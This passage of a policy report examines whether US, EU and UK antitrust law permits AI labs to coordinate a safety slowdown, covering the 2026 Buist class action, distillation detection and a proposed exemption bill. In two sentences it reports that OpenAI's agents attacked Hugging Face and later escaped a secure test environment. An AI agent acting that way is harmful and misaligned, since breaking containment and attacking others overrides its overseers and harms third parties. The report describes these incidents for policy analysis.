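Economists say the members of a cartel have to agree on a limit, detect cheating and punish it, and a well-designed AI pause would require much the same. The states in the coal case had only circumstantial evidence of an agreement, but a plaintiff suing over such a pause could produce the contract.

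A looser arrangement reduces this risk but gives the labs less reason to trust one another. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A public offer is not an agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as violations of the FTC Act even when nobody accepted. A lab's lawyers would therefore want to keep such statements general.

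### Can safety justify the agreement?

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to an agreement between AI labs. The society's code of ethics barred members from competitive bidding, so clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the price. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act.

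The justices held that it was irrelevant whether cheap engineering was safe, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and courts could not reopen that choice. An industry that believed its special characteristics made competition harmful had to take its argument to Congress. The Court ruled similarly in a 1990 case about lawyers who refused to represent poor defendants until the city of Washington raised their fees. It held that the boycott was per se illegal, even though better pay might have improved the defence of people facing prison.

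Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind. A collapsing bridge harms the people on it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm millions who never bought anything from a lab. A judge might find this persuasive for a monitored pause with a clear trigger. Its legal weakness is that the engineers also argued that the public was in danger. The labs would be claiming a larger danger, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on the danger's size.

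The labs could try to avoid the problem by arguing that a pause helps competition. A disaster might frighten customers away or lead governments to ban powerful models, so a short pause that prevented one could mean more AI services in the long run. In principle this argument counts, because antitrust law treats more output as a benefit to competition.

The labs would find it very hard to prove that a pause benefits customers overall. Suppose that a six-month pause costs customers $20 billion, and that a disaster would cost them $1 trillion in lost services. The pause saves them $30 billion on average if it makes a disaster three percentage points less likely, but only $10 billion, less than the pause costs them, if it makes a disaster one point less likely. These numbers are invented, but a real court would have no reliable way to choose between one point and three. Much of the harm from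 a disaster would also fall on people outside the market, and US courts generally don't count benefits to them. Under the per se rule, the labs would not be allowed to present the calculation.

Another argument is that the pause is *ancillary*, meaning it supports a lawful joint project and is reasonably necessary to it. Courts judge ancillary restraints under the rule of reason. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), which Felstead cites, two retailers planned a shared building and agreed not to sell each other's main products there. The court accepted that this agreement could be legal because it made the joint project possible.

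This could protect some narrow promises. A lab that tests a competitor's unreleased model could agree not to use what it learns in its own products, since the competitor wouldn't hand over the model without that assurance. Two labs that jointly studied a dangerous flaw might also agree not to release the models they were studying until they had finished. But a general slowdown covers products outside any joint project, and the labs can do safety research together without it. A court would probably see the slowdown as the main purpose of the agreement and the research as secondary.

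The engineers' case makes it easier for the labs to defend agreements on standards. The Supreme Court accepted that ethical rules may sometimes regulate competition in a way that promotes it. Customers cannot easily judge whether a model is safe, so a common test that lets them compare models would make competition work better. This defence fits joint testing and published standards well, but it does not extend to an agreement merely to slow down, which would probably lose in court without government support.

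### How the labs compare with the banks and insurers

The table's second column covers the four climate finance groups. The third covers a hypothetical voluntary pacing agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, whose heads all backed some version of Amodei's proposal.

| | Climate finance alliances | Pacing agreement between AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | From 30 insurers to over 700 investors at their peaks | Four |
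| Do members compete directly? | Yes, but not with the polluters they wanted to change | Yes, in the products they would slow |
| Whose output is limited? | Mainly that of coal, oil and other polluting companies, and possibly members' own lending or cover | The labs' own |
| Home jurisdiction | Many countries; all eight founding insurers were European | The United States, though DeepMind has its headquarters in London |
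| US exposure | Small for some members, very large for others | Very large for all |
| Benefit to members | Mostly prestige and standing with clients | Time for safety work without losing ground to one another |
| Main firms outside | Lenders, insurers and investors that could take the business members turned down | Chinese developers that could catch up |

The most damaging difference for the labs is that they would be limiting their own output, so a plaintiff would have a good chance of getting the per se ruling that the states in the coal case did not get. Customers could also claim damages more easily than the households in that case could, because AI labs sell subscriptions directly to the public. Customers would still have trouble proving their losses, because nobody knows what an unreleased model would have cost or done.

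AI labs would also find it harder to avoid US antitrust law. BlackRock kept a subsidiary in Climate Action 100+, and a bank could in theory have made promises only about its European lending. A lab builds one model and sells it worldwide, so it can't slow development for Europe alone.

Climate Action 100+ could lose dozens of investors with little effect on the rest, but a pact among only four labs could barely survive the loss of one. Suppose each lab values the extra safety at $5 billion a year, has expected legal costs of $1.5 billion, and loses $1 billion in business to Chinese developers. Each lab then has a net gain of $2.5 billion a year while all four take part. If one leaves and takes $3 billion in business from each of the others, those three each lose $500 million a year and have reason to leave too.

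The labs' policies suggest that they worry about this. According to Rodriguez in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

The Chinese developers make joining the pact riskier for American labs, because they can catch up while the labs slow down. But they would help the defence in a rule-of-reason case, since customers who could switch to a strong Chinese model would suffer less from an American slowdown. Both effects depend on how far behind the Chinese developers are. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for pacing to threaten the Western lead. If he is right, the labs would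 risk less by joining but would have a weaker argument that competition continued.

Bringing China into an agreement would require a kind of verification that doesn't yet exist. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem with the missile treaties of the Cold War. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

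Other differences make an AI pact *less* fragile. Membership would be worth more to a lab than it was to a bank, which kept lending much as before and had little to lose by leaving. If a lab's leaders believe that a race could end in catastrophe, they will accept more legal risk to prevent one. Some critics doubt that the labs are sincere, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. But even a self-interested lab could value the pact highly if it let the company spend less on the race without falling behind.

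The labs also don't need state licences like those that made insurers so easy to threaten. Their US exposure is more equal than the insurers' was, so no member is the obvious first to leave, although a serious lawsuit could frighten all four at once. Opinion on AI also divides less clearly along party lines than opinion on climate policy. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. A politician would therefore gain less from attacking the pact, but a customer could still sue for treble damages.

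### The same pact under EU and UK law

Article 101 would also apply to a pacing agreement. It bans, for example, agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", and a pacing agreement would limit technical development on purpose. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen for agreeing not to compete on cleaner exhausts. It treated that agreement as a restriction by object, and would probably treat a pacing agreement the same way.

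Unlike in the United States, the labs could still try to show that the agreement met the four conditions of Article 101(3):

- They would have to argue that safer development counts as technical progress even if it is slower. That is plausible but untested.
- Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. This should be easier than for many climate agreements, because so many of the people whom a catastrophe would harm also use AI.
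- The restriction must be indispensable. The labs could argue that if only one of them stopped, another would take the lead and nobody would be safer. But they would also have to show that nothing milder, such as joint testing, would be enough.
- Real competition must remain. The labs could go on competing on price and features, and Chinese models would help here too. A tight limit on capability would remove much of what they compete on.

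The labs would have to prove all four, and their evidence about the risk of catastrophe would be as uncertain in Brussels as in Texas, but the EU authorities would at least consider it. A pause after a failed test would have a better chance than a general slowdown because it would be shorter and respond to a specific danger.

The milder forms of cooperation are legally safer. A 2023 EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of at most 25 per cent. Joint safety research could qualify, although the leading labs might exceed that share. The exemption does not cover agreements to limit output.

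Neither the Commission nor the CMA appears to have published guidance on when rivals may cooperate on AI safety. Both joined the American agencies in a statement on competition in generative AI in July 2024, but it dealt with keeping markets open. The labs could not rely on the CMA's broader way of counting benefits, which applies only to climate agreements. The EU has imposed some safety duties directly. Felstead notes that its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report on them, which raises the minimum safety standard for every lab without an agreement between them.

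## Has antitrust pressure already changed what AI labs do?

AI labs say antitrust law had limited what they discussed with one another even before anyone sued them. Four customers sued in September 2026, six days after the heads of the leading labs publicly backed slower development. No lab is known to have withdrawn from a commitment as a result, but the labs had made very few commitments to one another.

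### What the labs avoided before the lawsuit

The best evidence concerns distillation, which means copying a model by training another one on its outputs. A Chinese developer can do this by opening accounts with an American lab and asking its model a huge number of questions. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed signs of such campaigns on an industrial scale, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

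If a developer spreads a campaign of questions over accounts at three labs, all three may miss it because each sees only part. They would have a better chance of noticing if they compared records. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that labs share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. Hashing scrambles a prompt so that two labs can tell whether they received the same one without showing each other the text.

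Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all.

This fits an earlier report. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the three labs had begun sharing information through the forum to detect distillation. So the labs were cooperating on detection but had not started on a joint response.

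A cautious lawyer would draw roughly the same line, between sharing facts about an attack and agreeing on a response. A competitor learns little about a lab's prices or future products from facts about an attack. But a joint response could easily be a restraint of trade. If the labs agreed to close the same customers' accounts, for example, a plaintiff could call it a group boycott. The attorneys general suspected the insurers of such a boycott.

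The labs could also agree to offer their most powerful new models only to trusted partners at first. One lab would achieve little by doing this alone, because anyone trying to copy its model could distil a competitor's similar model instead. But Just Security warns that if all the labs delayed wider release together, the arrangement could resemble an output restriction.

Meserole said that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a smaller change in a related gap, between the labs' closed models and models that anyone can download. In hacking and other cyber skills, the downloadable models were six to ten months behind in 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026. These figures support the claim that the gap is closing, but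 they don't show how much of the change came from distillation, or how much of the distillation a joint response would have prevented.

The labs have an interest in blaming antitrust law, because an exemption would be valuable to them and legal risk is a more respectable reason for not cooperating than rivalry. Just Security's contributors are not neutral either, since they helped develop a bill that would protect such cooperation. They concede that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage the labs from cooperating.

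Still, Meserole's testimony is better evidence than a general complaint about legal uncertainty, because he described a particular conversation that had not taken place and he runs the organisation where it would have happened. His account also has some support from lab employees, who often say off the record that company lawyers are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that without official guidance those lawyers would be unlikely to let ordinary staff at different labs cooperate much.

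The lawyers' caution can slow work that is probably legal. A researcher who finds a weakness that also affects a competitor's model may want to call a counterpart there the same day. If a lawyer must review the facts first, the researcher may decide not to bother. A start-up with no legal department has even more reason to say nothing.

### From a staff statement to a lawsuit

The lawsuit grew out of a public discussion that began in July 2026. Senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* attributes the statement to the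 labs themselves. The difference matters because employees who sign a public statement do not usually commit their employer to anything.

Dario Amodei published his pacing proposal on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman answered that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but saw no need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He did not think the three companies needed a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of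 calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

### What the subscribers claim

The subscribers allege that the four companies breached Section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They argue that subscribers pay for a service that keeps getting better, so slower improvement makes a subscription worth less.

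They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual paid subscription to one of the four services since 12 September, according to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). They are asking for treble damages and a court order against joint limits on:

- the speed of model development;
- computing and training capacity;
- product release dates.

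Each company could still slow down by itself for safety reasons. The subscribers also don't object to the labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their case is stronger because they don't challenge either activity, since the law protects both independent decisions and lobbying.

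The subscribers also don't say that the labs' fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court took much the same position in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), so the subscribers can accept everything the labs say about the danger and still win on that point.

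### Is there an agreement?

The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The subscribers treat this as a strength. They call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance.

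They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies understood they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway. The first inference is weak. A company may ask permission to discuss limits because it has not discussed them yet. If courts treated such a request as proof of guilt, careful companies would stop asking.

Altman's remark is more useful to the subscribers, but ambiguous. He was talking about work to give the public confidence in AI safety, which could mean testing or outside evaluators. Lehane likewise described talks about safety. Neither said the labs had agreed on a speed.

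The replies to Amodei also differed considerably. Miller describes them as endorsements of "variations" on Amodei's proposal, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. The companies announced no common rate of progress, limit on computing power or starting date, so it is hard to say what they had committed to.

The court in the coal case treated signing the same public pledge as evidence of an agreement, but not as an agreement in itself. A California judge does not have to follow that ruling, and the facts here are better for the plaintiffs. The labs replied within hours, directly to a competitor's proposal, so their replies look more like an exchange of promises than the asset managers' sign-ups did.

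The July statement gives the subscribers another argument. If a lab loses business by slowing down alone, a slowdown makes commercial sense only when its competitors slow down too. Courts often treat conduct as evidence of an agreement if it would be irrational without one. But the subscribers would first have to identify a slowdown, and the employees had asked the government for help.

If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, the subscribers can demand records of the talks that Lehane mentioned, which could settle the matter. A memo that set a ceiling on training runs would greatly strengthen their case, while notes about how to contain a runaway agent would help the labs.

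### The difficulty of proving harm

The subscribers sued on 18 September, six days after the alleged agreement. Even a firm deal between the four companies could hardly have changed what customers received in that time. AI labs spend months developing a model, so the first products made worse by a deal would have come out later.

Even a per se ruling would not remove this problem, because to collect damages the subscribers must still show that they lost money themselves.

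Suppose, for illustration, that 50 million people each pay $20 a month and that a slowdown makes the service 5 per cent less valuable. Over six days, each subscriber loses 20 cents and the class loses $10 million, which the court would triple to $30 million. Over a year, each subscriber loses $12 and the class loses $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. The suit is therefore a small financial threat so far, but it would become a large one if the labs did slow down together.

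The subscribers would also have to separate the effects of an agreement from those of each lab's own decisions. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. These measures began before Amodei's essay. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused training a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI could attribute a late product to either incident.

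The request for a court order is less vulnerable on this point, because US law lets a plaintiff seek one to prevent a threatened loss. But the threat has to be real, and the labs could argue that they have no joint limit for the court to forbid.

### Where the case stands

The dispute has so far concerned procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case from the rest and to move the claims against it from court to private arbitration. The subscribers opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to split the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). There was still no known ruling on whether the subscribers had described a valid antitrust claim.

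SpaceXAI has reason to want a separate case, since in a joint one a jury would also hear about its competitors' meetings. It doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Lehane did not name it among the companies OpenAI had been working with. The public evidence against it is mainly Musk's endorsement of pacing.

This is the closest any of the four has come to leaving the group, but it is a defence tactic and doesn't show that the company has given up the policy that provoked the lawsuit.

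### How officials responded

The Trump administration was suspicious of the request for an exemption. On 15 September, three days after the essay and before the lawsuit, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He argued that the regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the existing ones stop competing. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

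At another event he said that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors.

The labs may also have broadened their request. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. If that description is accurate, Ferguson had more reason for suspicion than Amodei's wording suggests.

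The Justice Department was friendlier. Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law already left room for cooperation on safety. He said anyone at a frontier lab who had a concern "would get a meeting". That offer does not protect a lab from a customer's lawsuit.

Biden administration officials were no more supportive of an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who had led the Antitrust Division, argued that companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate safety work.

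Kanter's second point is a fair challenge to the labs, because if the law already permits most safety work, some of their caution is unnecessary. But he was speaking about legitimate collaboration in general, and it is unclear whether that would include a joint limit on the speed of AI development. The labs' lawyers would want to know before anyone discussed specific limits.

According to Tom's Hardware, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". Given that view, a lab could not expect much help from the White House.

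Some members of Congress worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Others had already proposed a bill in July to protect some kinds of cooperation. Smaller developers also objected. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

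Critics on the right called the plan a cartel. The American Conservative made the familiar objection that only established companies could afford to follow the rules. That objection is less persuasive against a voluntary slowdown by the leading developers, because smaller ones would have time to catch up unless they had to slow down too.

The proposal was unpopular in China as well. Amodei had written that he wanted to slow Chinese progress and widen the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily replied that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global".

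### Have the labs changed course?

AI labs have continued to cooperate in public. OpenAI requested other labs' training figures in November, two months after the *Buist* lawsuit. It would probably not have done this if it feared the suit, because an opposing lawyer could present the figures as a way of checking whether competitors had slowed down.

Anthropic also went ahead with outside evaluators, the part of Amodei's plan it had promised to carry out alone. It has hired the consulting firm Accenture to do the work for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative.

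By the end of November, Amodei was emphasising legislation more, and the lawsuit may have encouraged this. The change was small, since he had already favoured regulation in September.

Antitrust law seems to have influenced the form of the labs' restraint more than the amount. OpenAI paused its own training, and Anthropic admitted evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but the four companies have announced no joint limit on computing power, training or releases. Antitrust risk, which Amodei cited before anyone sued, is one likely reason. The labs would also have had trouble agreeing on a limit and checking that everyone obeyed it, so the absence of a deal after two months is weak evidence of legal pressure.

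### Compared with the climate alliances

The table compares the labs with the three alliances that closed or suspended their work. For the labs, it counts from Amodei's essay.

| Group | Start | First legal threat | First lawsuit | First large exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | July 2021 | Republican politicians, late 2022 | None known | Munich Re, March 2023 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | April 2021 | Republican politicians, late 2022 | None known | Six large US banks, from December 2024 |
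| Net Zero Asset Managers initiative | 2020 | Republican politicians, late 2022 | Texas and ten other states against three managers, November 2024 | Vanguard, late 2022 |
| AI labs | 12 September 2026 | Four subscribers, 18 September 2026 | The same case | None known |

The insurers had almost a year and a half before the first threats, while the labs had six days. Politicians threatened the climate alliances for years but rarely sued, whereas the labs' customers went straight to court.

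The four subscribers who sued have less power over the labs than the attorneys general who sent the letter had over the insurers. The attorneys general could also invoke state insurance law. The subscribers can only ask a judge for money and an order, and even if they add other customers to the class, they cannot threaten a lab's right to operate.

By mid-November no state attorney general appeared to have challenged the labs' coordination. One who did would have public money and investigators, and perhaps a political reason to continue after a private plaintiff would have settled. The federal response has also been milder than it was on climate. Ferguson's FTC supported the states against the asset managers and made the truck makers renounce their agreement. On AI, he attacked the request for special treatment but did not threaten a case over the labs' talks.

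It is too early to conclude that antitrust pressure deters AI labs less than it deterred insurers. Munich Re left its alliance 20 months after it launched, and the big American banks stayed in theirs for more than three and a half years. *Buist* was only two months old in mid-November.

A lab's exit would also be harder to see than a bank's. When a bank left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, its name came off a public list of members, and journalists could report the date. The labs have no such list, so one could abandon pacing by developing its next model at full speed, and outsiders might not notice until the model came out.

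## What legal protection or design could keep an AI safety pact together?

Only Congress can reliably stop both state attorneys general and private plaintiffs from winning antitrust cases over an AI safety pact. A bill introduced in July 2026 would give labs a defence, even for a coordinated pause, but they would have to prove their motives in court. Labs can avoid most of the legal risk by making their promises separately, but then they cannot enforce one another's promises.

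A good test of any protection is whether it would have shielded the climate finance alliances from state attorneys general, congressional investigators and private plaintiffs.

### Guidance from the federal agencies

From 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines covered joint research, information sharing and some trade association work, and included "safety zones" for certain collaborations, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2025). One zone covered firms that together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. No zone protected agreements that were per se illegal.

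The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They argued that the text took no account of technologies such as AI and risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). They also cited newer court decisions, according to Stevens & Lee's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 for the withdrawal.

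Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has said the withdrawal was made "entirely out of spite and resentment". The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had issued no replacement by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said in March that businesses needed "clear, stable guidance" (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). In September the department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, but it appears to have issued none by the end of November.

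The agencies did something similar in 2014, when they declared that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement covered technical information, such as the signature of an attack, but not prices or business plans. An AI version might free labs to discuss how to counter distillation, but according to Mondaq it probably would not settle whether they may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has cited airlines as a precedent for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But airlines that share fault reports still decide separately how many flights to run.

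Agency guidance fails the test. The 2000 guidelines, still in force at the time, did not stop Munich Re from leaving the insurers' alliance or the 23 attorneys general from writing their letter. Guidance written for climate agreements might have reassured more lawyers or persuaded a court, but it would not have bound the states or private plaintiffs, and a new administration could have withdrawn it. A lab can ask the agencies about a particular plan, but Just Security notes that they often take months to answer.

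### Smaller damages for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 for research alone, requires courts to judge joint research and production ventures under the rule of reason. If the firms notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of the usual triple damages. This limit also applies to state antitrust claims. Members of a venture that gave notice but unlawfully cost customers $600 million would therefore owe about that much instead of $1.8 billion.

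The act does not exempt anyone from antitrust law, so an attorney general can still investigate the venture and a customer can still sue. It also does not protect promises to restrict a member's other research, unless the venture needs them to prevent misuse of what the members share. A pacing agreement would restrict that other research. Congress extended the act to standards bodies in 2004, but left out the companies that take part in them. An AI standards body might therefore qualify for the act's protection while the labs that wrote the standard remained exposed to treble damages.

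Just Security points out that the notification procedure also suits formal ventures better than the quick contacts between researchers that AI safety often needs. At best, the act would have reduced the insurers' worst possible loss, but it could not have stopped the attorneys general from demanding documents.

### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, also from opposite parties, introduced it in the House. It would exempt some cooperation from antitrust law if the purpose is to reduce one of six risks:

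- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure or makes its operators lose control of it.
- People become much less able to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that makes any of these outcomes substantially more likely.
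- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model, either on behalf of one of those four countries or in a way that creates one of the other risks.

The sponsors mainly promote the bill as a response to Chinese labs copying AI models. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, reports that Chinese labs used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. But the bill also covers loss of control and self-improving AI, the dangers that motivated Dario Amodei's pacing proposal.

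Labs could share information, software and staff to deal with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. A coordinated pause fits this wording, and a pacing agreement probably does too. Just Security gives the milder example of labs allowing the government more time to review new frontier models before release. A recent executive order asks them for 30 days, and several labs might allow more, but only if their competitors did the same.

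A joint delay would be protected only if the labs first sent the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. They would not need approval, and the notice would stay secret.

An earlier version, which Latta offered in June, was weaker. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) protected exchanges of information about a joint delay but did not expressly protect the agreement itself. The labs would also have lost their protection if either the Justice Department or the FTC decided they were acting in bad faith. Under the July bill, the Justice Department would have to go to court, and the FTC has no special role.

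### What a lab would still have to prove

A lab that claimed the exemption would have to show it was more likely than not that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk. "Exclusively" means that no more than an insubstantial part of the conduct could serve another purpose. Amodei's reassurance to labs about their commercial advantage would make this harder to show.

This burden matters even to a lab that would win. Judges rarely dismiss a case at the start when the defence depends on the defendant's motives, so the plaintiff would probably obtain internal documents before the lab won. In a hypothetical case over a pause, a lab with a 10 per cent chance of losing $2 billion has an expected loss of $200 million. If the new defence would defeat three-quarters of the claims that would otherwise succeed, the expected loss falls to $50 million, but the lab would still have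 to pay its lawyers.

The bill's effect on state antitrust claims is its least certain part. The bill borrows its definition of antitrust law from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which includes state antitrust laws if they are consistent with the federal ones. A state attorney general therefore could not avoid the exemption by suing under a state law that copies Section 1. If the state's law were stricter, the attorney general could argue that it conflicted with federal law and so fell outside the definition. The lab would answer that federal law prevails in a conflict, and a court would have to decide.

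The exemption also covers only antitrust law. A similar exemption for climate agreements would have weakened the boycott accusation against the insurers, but not the accusation under state insurance law. AI labs don't need insurance licences, but a hostile state could still bring a consumer protection case or refuse to buy their products.

The antitrust threat could come from either party. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the attorney general's office in five states that month, including Texas and Iowa. Both states are plaintiffs in the coal case. A pact that relied on friendly state officials would have to win over new ones after each election.

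### The cybersecurity law it copies

The 2014 statement on cybersecurity did not reassure enough companies, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. The AI bill repeats much of the act's wording but differs in important ways.

| | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | AI bill of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What firms may do together | Share technical details of cyber threats and defences, and help one another against attacks | Share information and help on six AI risks, and agree to delay or limit AI |
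| Private lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss suits over sharing that followed the act | The lab must prove its good faith and purpose |
| State law | Covers consistent antitrust laws and overrides state rules that restrict the sharing | Covers antitrust laws that do not conflict with federal law, but has no clause overriding other state rules |
| Information the exemption does not cover | Prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive plans | Prices and costs |
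| Expiry | 11 December 2026, unless Congress extends it | None |

The shorter list of excluded information is probably deliberate. Labs trying to detect distillation need to compare suspicious accounts, and they cannot coordinate a delay without discussing their plans. But an ordinary cartel would want the same information, so distinguishing safety cooperation from collusion depends more on the purpose test here than it does in cybersecurity.

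A temporary exemption can also lapse, as the older law did for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 before Congress revived it. The House's defence bill would extend the law to 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If an AI pact's exemption lapsed during a pause, the labs would have to choose between resuming work and risking treble damages.

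### The case against an exemption

Critics fear that an exemption would protect the largest labs from competition. The newsletter aicentral argues that a lab that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. For example, the leading labs could choose a test that their finished models already pass and that a newcomer would need a year to prepare for. The newsletter offers no proof that any lab has done this, but the worry is reasonable, given that the conduit makers packed a standards meeting in the 1980s.

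Google's support for the bill is unlikely to reassure these critics. But Encode AI, an advocacy group, also supports it, and smaller developers could use the exemption too. Many of these developers have no other forum for sharing information about threats, since the Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members. The bill would not require the large labs to include them in an agreement, though.

The other objection is that labs could use safety as a cover for collusion. In response, the sponsors point to the burden of proof, the advance notice and a requirement that labs have internal controls to keep shared information from being used for other purposes. Schiff's office also says that price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal. In the bill, however, that list applies only to the sharing of information and assistance. A joint price rise would still be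 illegal because it is not a delay. A joint refusal to serve certain customers is harder to classify, since labs could describe it as a limit on the "use" of AI.

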